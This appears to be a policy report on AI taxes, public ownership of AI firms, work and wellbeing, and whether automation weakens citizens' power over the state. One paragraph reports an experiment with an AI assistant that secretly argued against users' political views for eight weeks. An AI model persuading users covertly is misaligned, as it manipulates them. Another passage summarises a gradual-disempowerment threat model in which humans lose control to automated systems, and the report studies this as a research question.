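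The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit. The public would get a say over technology as well as an income, but the two can conflict. A system that replaced a million office workers might raise everyone's dividend while harming those workers, and the bill doesn't rank its goals. Sanders has said that board members could try to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses.

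Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. He also objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The bill treats AI as a public resource too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public some share of the profits, but it doesn't show why the share should be half or why chipmakers should be included.

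Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to keep these companies from ever failing. The bill only bans bailouts that use money from the fund. Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and might want to if millions of voters expected a dividend from it.

The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 lists one sponsor, and the last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although President Trump has also spoken of making the American public "a partner" in AI companies.

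### Altman's move from cash to ownership

According to Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough to handle the economic changes AI brings. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing capacity.

OpenAI has since offered the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Euronews report on Gooya News that cites the Financial Times. Altman wants Anthropic, Google and Meta to do the same. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each person about $6. Sanders considers the offer far too small. Trump confirmed the talks but did not announce a deal.

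The offer fits Altman's argument that citizens should own part of what AI produces, but it also serves OpenAI, which hopes to ease political pressure in Washington. The offer is too small to replace a basic income.

Computing capacity would be harder to live on than cash because people can't pay rent with it. Those without a profitable use for it would have to sell it, probably to large companies. A fixed number of tokens would also lose value as token prices fell, whereas a fixed share of all computing capacity would hold its value better if demand grew at the same time.

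### Taxing AI to pay for jobs

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would use the money to employ people. His *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced on 6 August, would create a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor, modeled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which employed more than three million people at its peak.

Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an AI company would owe 2% of the value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. For example, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue that processed $20 billion worth of tokens, many of them for free users, would pay $400 million instead of $300 million. Casar chose the higher amount so that companies could not avoid the tax by redefining a token.

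These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, so the tax would start well before any jobs crisis. The rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses a measure called U-4, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they believe there is no work for them. Like the ordinary unemployment rate, it doesn't count people who have moved to worse-paid work.

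States, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits would compete for grants to hire people in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. This is a job creation programme rather than a job guarantee, because no one would have a right to a job.

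The 3% tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of taxable revenue, enough for 60,000 jobs at $50,000 each. A programme as large as the one in the 1930s would cost about $165 billion a year, and funding it at that rate would require $5.5 trillion of AI revenue. The programme could therefore help with moderate job losses, but mass unemployment would require much higher rates or other taxes.

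Supporters see the automatic increase as a kind of insurance. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That isn't quite right, because AI could still generate enormous taxable revenue by helping people work. The tax rate could also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

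Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to fix the public finances. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that they would reform taxes on capital more broadly. Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from an AI tax would grow along with job losses. But the government could fund the same jobs programme from a broader tax and still link the programme's budget to unemployment.

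The Tax Foundation disputes another argument for the bill, that the tax system favours machines. It points out that firms can deduct workers' pay in full but have historically had to deduct equipment over several years. This comparison leaves out the payroll taxes that employers and workers pay on wages, which don't apply to software.

By late August the bill had three cosponsors and had not come to a vote. This bill and Sanders's will both lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

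### What people lose besides pay

Casar opposes spreading the money across the population. He told The New York Times that a small basic income for everyone would be "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute (TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*). There is good evidence that losing a job hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix.

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

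Later studies support much of this. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) pooled hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Part of the gap exists because people in poor health lose jobs more often, but mental health also worsened after people lost work and improved when they found it again. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed German men over several years and found that lost income explained only a small part of unemployed men's unhappiness.

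The most direct comparison of work and cash comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others about the same amount in cash. Work substantially improved wellbeing, while cash alone had no significant effect. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. These refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the benefit would probably be smaller for people with clubs, hobbies and family nearby.

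### Must the activity be a job?

Unemployment may hurt people more because they are expected to work than because they miss the work itself. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they still had no job. Retirement mainly changed their status, since pensioners are not expected to work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more people around them were also unemployed.

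If shame causes much of the harm, a payment that everyone receives could reduce it, and so could a society in which fewer people worked. But a 22-year-old who has never had a job may not feel the same relief as pensioners, who can look back on a working life.

People may also need less work than a full-time job provides. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that British people who moved into work had better mental health even if they worked only eight hours a week or less, and that longer hours brought little further gain. Sharing out the remaining work could therefore preserve much of its psychological value. Fortune (2026) published an argument that labour-saving technology could bring a four-day week to some sectors without an equal cut in pay. To produce as much in four days as in five, workers would have to produce 25% more per hour, and employers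 would have to pass that gain on as free time instead of cutting staff.

A job guarantee gives people work directly. In 2020 Austria's public employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) found that participants had higher incomes, more structured days and a stronger sense of being valued, though their physical health did not improve. Only a few dozen people took part, so the trial can't show whether a government could organise useful work for millions.

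The case for guaranteed public jobs depends on how much useful work still needs people. Child care, repairs and help for older people could occupy many of them today, and a guaranteed wage would also make it easier to refuse a badly paid private job. But an insurance analyst would need training before wiring houses, and parents would suffer if a nursery closed whenever private hiring recovered. If a robot could do a $40,000 public job for $5,000, the state would be spending an extra $35,000 a year to keep someone occupied. It might do better to pay that person an income and spend a little on choirs, sports clubs and adult education.

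Participation income is a compromise between a job guarantee and a basic income. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed it in 1996 as a payment to people who work, study, care for someone or do approved voluntary work, with exceptions for those who are too ill or too old. A daughter looking after her father would qualify, whereas a job guarantee might require her to leave him and take a public job. Deciding which activities count is difficult. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) argues that officials would either have to check people's activities closely, which is expensive and intrusive, or accept almost anything. If they accepted almost anything, the scheme would in effect be a basic income that takes more work to administer.

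An unconditional payment leaves people to find activities for themselves. In the trial in Texas and Illinois, recipients spent most of the time they freed up on leisure, and recipients in the German trial saw more of their friends. This may be a good use of time for someone who already has a job, a family or a circle of friends. People who have lost their main source of company may need somewhere to go as well as an income, and a government can pay for both without making one depend on the other.

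## Would citizens lose bargaining power if the state no longer needed their work?

Citizens would probably lose some bargaining power, because a government that doesn't need their work or taxes has less to lose by refusing their demands. Elections could still protect people who produce nothing, but only while officials, judges and soldiers insist on carrying out the results.

### What citizens can withhold

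Citizens have five main sources of power over a state, and automation would affect each of them differently.

| Source of power | What citizens can do | How automation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Remove a government | Only indirectly, if officials stop carrying out the result |
| Taxes | Evade them, earn less or emigrate | The state taxes companies that use machines instead |
| Labour | Strike | Machines keep working |
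| Military and administrative service | Refuse an order | Machines replace soldiers, police and clerks |
| Revolt | Riot or overthrow the government | Surveillance and autonomous weapons make revolt easier to suppress |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state's reliance on people may do more than elections to keep it responsive to them. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, an argument drawn partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Dictators depend on people too, because the police and the army can refuse to fire on a crowd or can stand aside while others overthrow the regime.

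### A government weighs a demand

Suppose a government collects revenue of 100 and its citizens demand a transfer that costs 20. If it refuses, they strike, evade taxes or leave, and the revenue that depends on their work falls by 40%. Then

cost of refusing = 40 × share of revenue that depends on citizens' work.

If taxes on labour provide 75% of government revenue, roughly their share of US federal revenue today, refusing the transfer costs the government 30, so it pays. If they provide 15%, refusing costs only 6, so the government refuses. The decision changes at a share of 50%.

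Elections raise the cost of refusing the transfer. Suppose refusing would make the government much more likely to lose the next election, and its members would give up 18 to avoid that risk. Refusing now costs 48 in the first case and 24 in the second, so the government pays the transfer in both. But it could also refuse the transfer and cancel the election. It would still face the strikes, and would have to spend another 10 to keep the army, police and officials loyal.

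| The government's choice | Cost if 75% of revenue depends on citizens' work | Cost if 15% does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the transfer | 20 | 20 |
| Refuse and face the voters | 48 | 24 |
| Refuse and cancel the election | 40 | 16 |

Paying is the cheapest choice at 75%, but cancelling the election is cheapest at 15%. At 15%, the vote protects citizens only if loyalty costs more than 14, for example because many officers would refuse to take part. If machines replaced most of those officers and loyalty cost only 2, cancelling would cost 8. Citizens are therefore in most danger if the state stops needing them as workers and as soldiers at the same time.

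Real politicians also have convictions, and a minister who believes in the transfer would see refusing it as a loss. The example shows only how much citizens could get from a government that did not care about them.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could give governments and companies a reason to stop investing in people. Their premise is that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools, reliable courts and a safety net that lets people take risks, because all of these raise earnings.

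If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, employers would stop hiring, and states would raise their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI. A better-educated population would no longer bring in more tax. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might also fall behind rivals that let those companies reinvest. People without earnings would then have little bargaining power and would end up relying on charity.

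Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. They expect AI to have stronger effects than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and because oil states still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy.

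Military technology has changed the balance of power between citizens and rulers before. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies. Power then became less concentrated and inequality fell, according to research that Drago and Laine cite. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

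The argument explains cuts to education better than cuts to income support. A government may expect to recover the cost of a child's schooling in tax, but it never had that reason to pay a pension. The claim about competition also depends on which tax the government uses. As the earlier comparison showed, a tax on land or consumption takes less from investment than a tax on all returns to capital.

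A richer government could more easily afford to be generous. If revenue in the example grew to 1,000 while citizens' work still supplied only 15 of it, a strike would cost the government 6 and the transfer would cost 2% of revenue instead of 20%. A little goodwill, or a wish to avoid unrest, might be enough to make the government pay the difference. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people comfortable, but doubt that any arrangement in which people have no power would last.

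### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, and governments automate defence and administration to keep up with their rivals. The companies use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion in favour of further automation. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few people will control everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the few could lose control as well.

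A basic income would not prevent citizens from losing bargaining power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live well on such payments while the economy increasingly serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because data-centre operators outbid them for land and energy. Linking the payment to consumer prices would help people meet those needs if the state could still collect the tax to fund it.

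The argument assumes that AI keeps taking over tasks until few people are essential. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and related accounts treat technological progress as uninterrupted. If automation stalled while some essential tasks still needed people, the workers who did those tasks could gain power. A few thousand technicians who kept the data centres running could harm the state more by striking than millions of office workers can now. They might use that power to raise their own pay, though, rather than to win a transfer for everyone.

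### Taxation, revolt and the vote

Both arguments draw on research into rentier states, which are funded mainly by rent, meaning income from a resource such as oil. The economist Hazem Beblawi defines them as states where foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people are involved in producing it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways in which such income could keep a government authoritarian. The government can use it to keep taxes low and hand out favours, so that people make fewer demands. It can also spend more on internal security. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the education and new occupations that help people organise.

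The idea that taxed citizens demand a say in government comes from early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax had to accept more representation. This pattern may not hold everywhere. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

Unlike oil income, much of the income from AI would go first to private companies, which could gain the bargaining power that taxpayers lose. If five AI companies each supplied 12% of revenue and one threatened to leave, the government in the example would stand to lose 12, twice what a strike by all its citizens would cost at a 15% share. Norway has reduced this risk by owning part of its oil. In October 2025, it expected to receive 239 billion kroner that year from its direct stakes in oil and gas fields, in addition to 373 billion in petroleum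 taxes, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025).

A second theory, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), is that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to avoid revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but people had little reason to believe the payments would continue after the unrest ended.

Suppose people can threaten a revolt in one year out of ten. If rulers pay them 20 in that year and nothing in the others, the payments average 2 a year, which may not be enough to prevent the revolt. With the vote, people can award themselves 20 every year. If they could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 18 and rulers could keep power by continuing them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, built a welfare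 state instead of democratizing. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal result behind this comparison, so the exact threshold matters less than the reasoning.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Denmark and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War also pushed them up. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition within the elite also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women.

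Their model assumes that rulers can't take the vote back once they have granted it, because people who have formed political parties are hard to exclude. AI could weaken that assumption. If machines made revolt hopeless, rulers would have less reason to offer anything new and less to fear from withdrawing what people already had.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. This was true both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private producers.

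Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil makes countries less democratic. They suspected that earlier studies had confused cause and effect, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has developed little else. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time. They found no sign of this effect, and concluded that at most 8 of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered from a resource curse.

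*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. Many oil countries did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but less so than countries without oil. The timing supports the rentier theory, since the effect appeared when governments began to receive the oil money.

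Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth harms democracy. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and found support for Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology, which politicians can't influence, to isolate the effect of oil. It finds that oil harms democracy, and that simpler methods often understate the harm because well-governed countries are more likely to produce oil.

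Oil income lets a state fund itself with less reliance on its citizens' work, so the closest test of whether this weakens their bargaining power is what happens when that income falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Protests and competitive elections became more common from around the time of the peak, and government revenue began to fall a year after it. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, but the scores showed no such rise in the decade before them.

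Swenson and Schmoll (2026) warn in *Ballots over Barrels* against blaming oil for every political crisis in an oil state. In Guyana, the ruling party delayed elections and then refused to hand over power for five months in 2020. Oil now supplies more than 37% of the country's government revenue, but production had barely started at the time. Swenson and Schmoll instead blame ethnic divisions, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy.

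Even where oil weakens democracy, people don't always end up poor. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared revolt. *Position* (2026), which argues for token taxes, therefore wrongly treats Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty. A basic income in a fully automated autocracy might leave citizens in a position closer to that of Omanis, who received good public services without gaining the power to remove their ruler.

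Together, these studies make it likely that income from outside the working population has helped autocracies survive since about 1980, but they provide much less evidence that such income destroys established democracies.

### Norway was a democracy first

Norway became independent in 1905 and had decades of stable democracy, a capable civil service and an active press before it discovered oil. When the oil money came, voters could already remove a government that wasted it. The country's sovereign wealth fund is now worth $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 for each inhabitant, according to Thorsson (2026) in *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*.

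Becoming democratic before finding oil seems to have protected other countries too. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that found oil with weighted mixes of similar countries that had not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. This is encouraging for Germany, Britain and other long-standing democracies, where voters could decide how to share AI income before the state came to depend on it.

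But Norway has never stopped needing its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army, courts and tax offices. In the bargaining example, a 70% share is enough for citizens to keep their bargaining power. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of Norwegian resource policy, adds that the country still relies so heavily on oil and gas that it is hard to say whether it has escaped the curse. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large outside income well, but its experience doesn't tell us what would happen if most citizens had nothing to withhold from the state.

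### Pensioners and other people who don't work

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. If governments paid only people whose work they needed, they would have cut pensions long ago.

Trammell and Ho also explain how such transfers could continue if only the rich paid for them. Each rich person would keep paying because anyone who evaded taxes would face inspectors and courts funded by the others. This arrangement does not depend on the recipients' labour. Trammell and Ho concede that it is fragile, since a shock could lead the rich to agree to stop paying.

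Pensioners have protections that the recipients of a basic income might lack. They vote, and many people feel that they have earned their pensions through decades of contributions. Workers also have reason to support pensions, because they expect to draw one themselves and would have to support their own parents if the state didn't. Owners of robots have no such reason to support a basic income, and a 25-year-old who has never found a job can't point to past contributions.

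Suppose 60 of a country's 100 voters work and 40 live mainly on transfers. The 40 need the support of at least 11 workers to win a vote. If automation leaves 10 owners and 90 recipients, the recipients can win any vote on their own, but they will have difficulty making the owners pay. The owners may move their wealth abroad, fund friendly politicians or threaten to stop investing, and the recipients can't answer with a strike.

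A payment can also shrink even when most people receive it. Alaska's dividend and Iran's cash payment both lost most of their value, although nearly everyone received them. Voters in both places had other income, however, and might have fought harder for a payment they lived on.

Pensions show that a democracy can keep paying people who no longer work while most other adults still do. No rich democracy has yet had an adult population that mostly does not work. Voters in such a country could probably keep some payment going, since cancelling elections is risky and a rich state could afford it. They would be less likely to secure a growing share of output or a say in how the economy develops.

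### Free from employers, dependent on the state

A basic income can give workers more bargaining power with employers. Someone who receives $12,000 a year can turn down dangerous night shifts and live cheaply while looking for something better. The employer then has to improve the job, raise the pay or buy a machine to do it. The trials provide mixed evidence of this power, since recipients in Kenya moved into self-employment but those in the United States did not find better-paid jobs.

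The freedom to turn down a job depends on an employer offering one. As machines improve, employers become more likely to buy them than to raise pay. Under full automation, people could still spend their days as they liked, but they would have no wages to bargain over.

Citizens without paid work would depend on the state for their income instead of on an employer. Halving a basic income would cut a person's total income by 10% if the payment made up a fifth of it, and by half if they had no other income. Someone who lost the payment usually couldn't get one from another state, whereas a worker who falls out with one employer can look for another.

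Politicians can exploit such dependence, especially when they choose who gets the money. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities that received oil royalties under a fixed formula. Local politicians could not influence the amount, so the payments were effectively random. The money helped incumbents win re-election where local institutions were weak, but made no difference where they were strong. Incumbents in places with weak institutions hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns.

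A mayor can't give a universal payment to supporters and withhold it from opponents. But a national government can still use the payment's amount or timing to win votes, as President Trump did with his promise of $5,000. It could also add conditions later, such as a clean criminal record or a registered address.

Liu argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that the problem starts earlier, when companies decide what to automate. The state then pays the people who lose out, and they can only ask for a larger payment. Companies may even automate faster if they know the state will pay. Liu would give workers a say through stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries. Unions are strong when employers need their members' work, so they could achieve more now than after automation had replaced most of their members. Employee ownership could last longer, because shareholders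 can vote even if they no longer work.

### Protecting the payment

Legal protection would have to cover the payment itself, whereas Alaska's constitution protects only the fund behind the dividend. A stronger law would give each resident a right to a set share of national income, let them sue for it and require a large legislative majority to reduce it. It could also forbid officials from suspending anyone's payment without a court order. But these rules would make it harder for a government facing a war or a recession to move money to where people needed it most.

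Residents would also depend less on any one office if their income came from several sources, such as a national payment, a dividend from a regional fund and returns on shares in their own name. According to Trammell and Ho, shareholders can keep receiving dividends wherever a company moves, while a state can tax only firms that do business within its borders. But a government that controls the courts and the police can seize shares as well as stop payments.

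All these safeguards rely on people willing to enforce them. In the bargaining example, a constitution makes it harder to keep officials and soldiers loyal, since it gives them a clear rule to defend and a reason to refuse orders. Keeping humans in the army, the police and the courts could therefore protect a basic income as much as the law that created it. AI might also help citizens notice abuses and organise against them, although governments would have the technology too.

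The *Position* paper argues that governments should pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to the right to a payment and to limits on automated policing. A later government could still repeal these laws, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that citizens cannot rely on a promise they can no longer enforce. Citizens would therefore do better to use their present bargaining power to secure votes, shares and control over the security forces than to seek a larger payment in the first year.

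## Could widely available AI give citizens more power over the state?

AI makes it much cheaper for people to press claims against the state, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them more likely to win. Governments can use the same technology to judge claims, look for fraud and monitor the population, and they have more data and the legal power to enforce their decisions. Widely available AI is therefore more likely to help citizens use their existing rights than to replace the bargaining power they would lose if the state no longer needed their work.

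### Three kinds of access

Most people use AI through a company, which runs the model on its own computers. Others run open models, whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Large open models need more powerful hardware than most households have, so many users rent it from a cloud company. People have the most control when they run an open model on hardware they own.

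| Access | If a company objects | If the state objects |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model | The company can refuse requests, change the model or close the account | The state can order the company to block users or hand over their records |
| An open model on rented hardware | The developer can't withdraw the model, but the cloud company can end the rental | The state can put pressure on the cloud company |
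| An open model on one's own hardware | No company can switch it off | The state can ban the model, seize the machine or restrict sales of chips |

Owning the hardware is expensive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a powerful AI chip, but they acknowledge that companies run models cheaply because they pool requests from many users. Someone who bought a $40,000 machine and used it for an hour a day would leave it idle 96% of the time. Twenty households could share it for $2,000 each, though they would then depend on whoever looked after it.

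Open models can be nearly as good as closed ones at practical tasks. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about American food stamps. In its June study, the open model MiniMax-M3 scored 64.1% at $0.25 per test, while the best closed model scored 68.1% at $1.89. By October the leading closed model had reached 76.9%, at $3.95. Vals AI considers none of them accurate enough to advise people unsupervised.

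A company could also use its model to influence people's opinions secretly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with an AI assistant that argued against a basic income with participants who supported it, and for one with those who opposed it. Eight weeks of this had little effect on their views. That is reassuring about persuasion, but a company can weaken its users without changing their minds, for example by refusing to help them challenge a government it wants to please.

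### Claims, appeals and taxes

People are already using AI to deal with the state. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outsiders attributed to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 than a year earlier and largely blame AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The paper can't show that AI caused these surges, and some began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

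American courts provide the best evidence on whether AI helps people win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. In two large categories of cases, Cohen-Sasson also looked for complaints with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of AI. These complaints cited more law than others, but the people who filed them were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

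AI may have made weak cases look stronger, or encouraged people to file cases that a lawyer would have turned down. More people could still win, since a 55% rise in filings would bring 55% more victories if the success rate held. But the rise does not seem to come mainly from poor people. Among plaintiffs without a lawyer, the share who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, and self-representation became less common in Social Security cases, the category closest to welfare.

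AI may help more when a trained person uses it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits difficult questions about food stamps. Caseworkers answered 49% correctly on their own, 57% with suggestions that were right 53% to 73% of the time, and 76% with suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time. However, a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by two-thirds. The researchers wrote the suggestions to control their quality, so the trial measures how people use advice, not how good any particular chatbot is.

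Many people never challenge a refusal. In American marketplace health insurance, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, although about a third of appeals succeeded. At the same rates, if a welfare agency refused 100,000 claims, about 340 people would win an appeal. If 5% appealed, 1,700 would win, provided the additional appeals were as strong.

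AI also lowers the cost of disputing a tax bill. A columnist for Computer Weekly estimates that an AI agent could have appealed against a British council tax band with one click, for about 12p, though the appeal might still have failed.

People who struggle with official language may gain the most. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a small pilot for people whose food stamps had not arrived. When one user switched to Haitian Creole, the model continued in that language. But AI can also invent rules and present them fluently. In a small sample described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to involve AI, and some took staff significant time to check.

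### Scrutiny and organising

A persistent person can use AI to wear down an evasive institution. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) complains that the European Commission often ignores requests for documents for months, and describes building an agent to file such requests by email. Once people have the documents, they can also use AI to search them for unusual payments or compare a draft law with what lobbyists asked for.

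These efforts achieve more when people share the results. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes information requests and the replies. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) explains that each published request adds to public knowledge and reduces the need for duplicates. If a thousand people privately ask their council the same question, the council has to handle a thousand requests, when one published reply could have informed them all.

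A Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease asked its supporters for help, and they used AI to send the city 3,682 submissions in a planning case where the previous record was 800, according to Scully and Henderson (2026), in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The track's operator calculated that council staff would need 45 days to read them. This tactic works best before everyone uses it. Councillors could once assume that anyone who wrote a long letter cared about the issue, but they can infer much less from a letter that takes seconds to produce. Votes and strikes keep their force better because nobody can produce them with so little effort.

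### Earning a living without a large employer

AI could also make people less dependent on employers and the state by helping them work for themselves. Drago and Laine suggest that small businesses could adapt models to their own local knowledge, and that each person could eventually have an AI agent that earns them income. They worry that an AI priced at $20,000 a year would be too expensive for an individual, even if it is a bargain for a company replacing an employee.

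Cheap AI would solve that problem but create another. Suppose a town has 60 bookkeepers, who each serve 20 small businesses, charge each business $2,000 a year and earn $40,000. AI lets each bookkeeper serve 60 businesses, and competition cuts the price to $700. The bookkeepers who stay in business earn $42,000 before paying for the AI, but the town needs only 20 of them. Its businesses save money, and might soon do their own books with the same AI. Equal access therefore protects people's incomes only if they also have something scarce to sell, such as trust, local knowledge or a licence.

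### What AI gives the state

Governments can use AI to make decisions faster and more consistently. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomised trial that AI may reduce differences between the decisions of individual officials. That would be fairer unless the common standard were wrong, in which case the error would affect everyone. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI won't replace the people who process claims. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports a member of Congress saying that some employees have reported incorrect information from the tools they already use.

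AI can also analyse far more camera footage, messages and financial records than human officials can. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress later protests. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI does not simply favour autocracies. Independent courts can limit government surveillance systems. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined records from several agencies to look for likely fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

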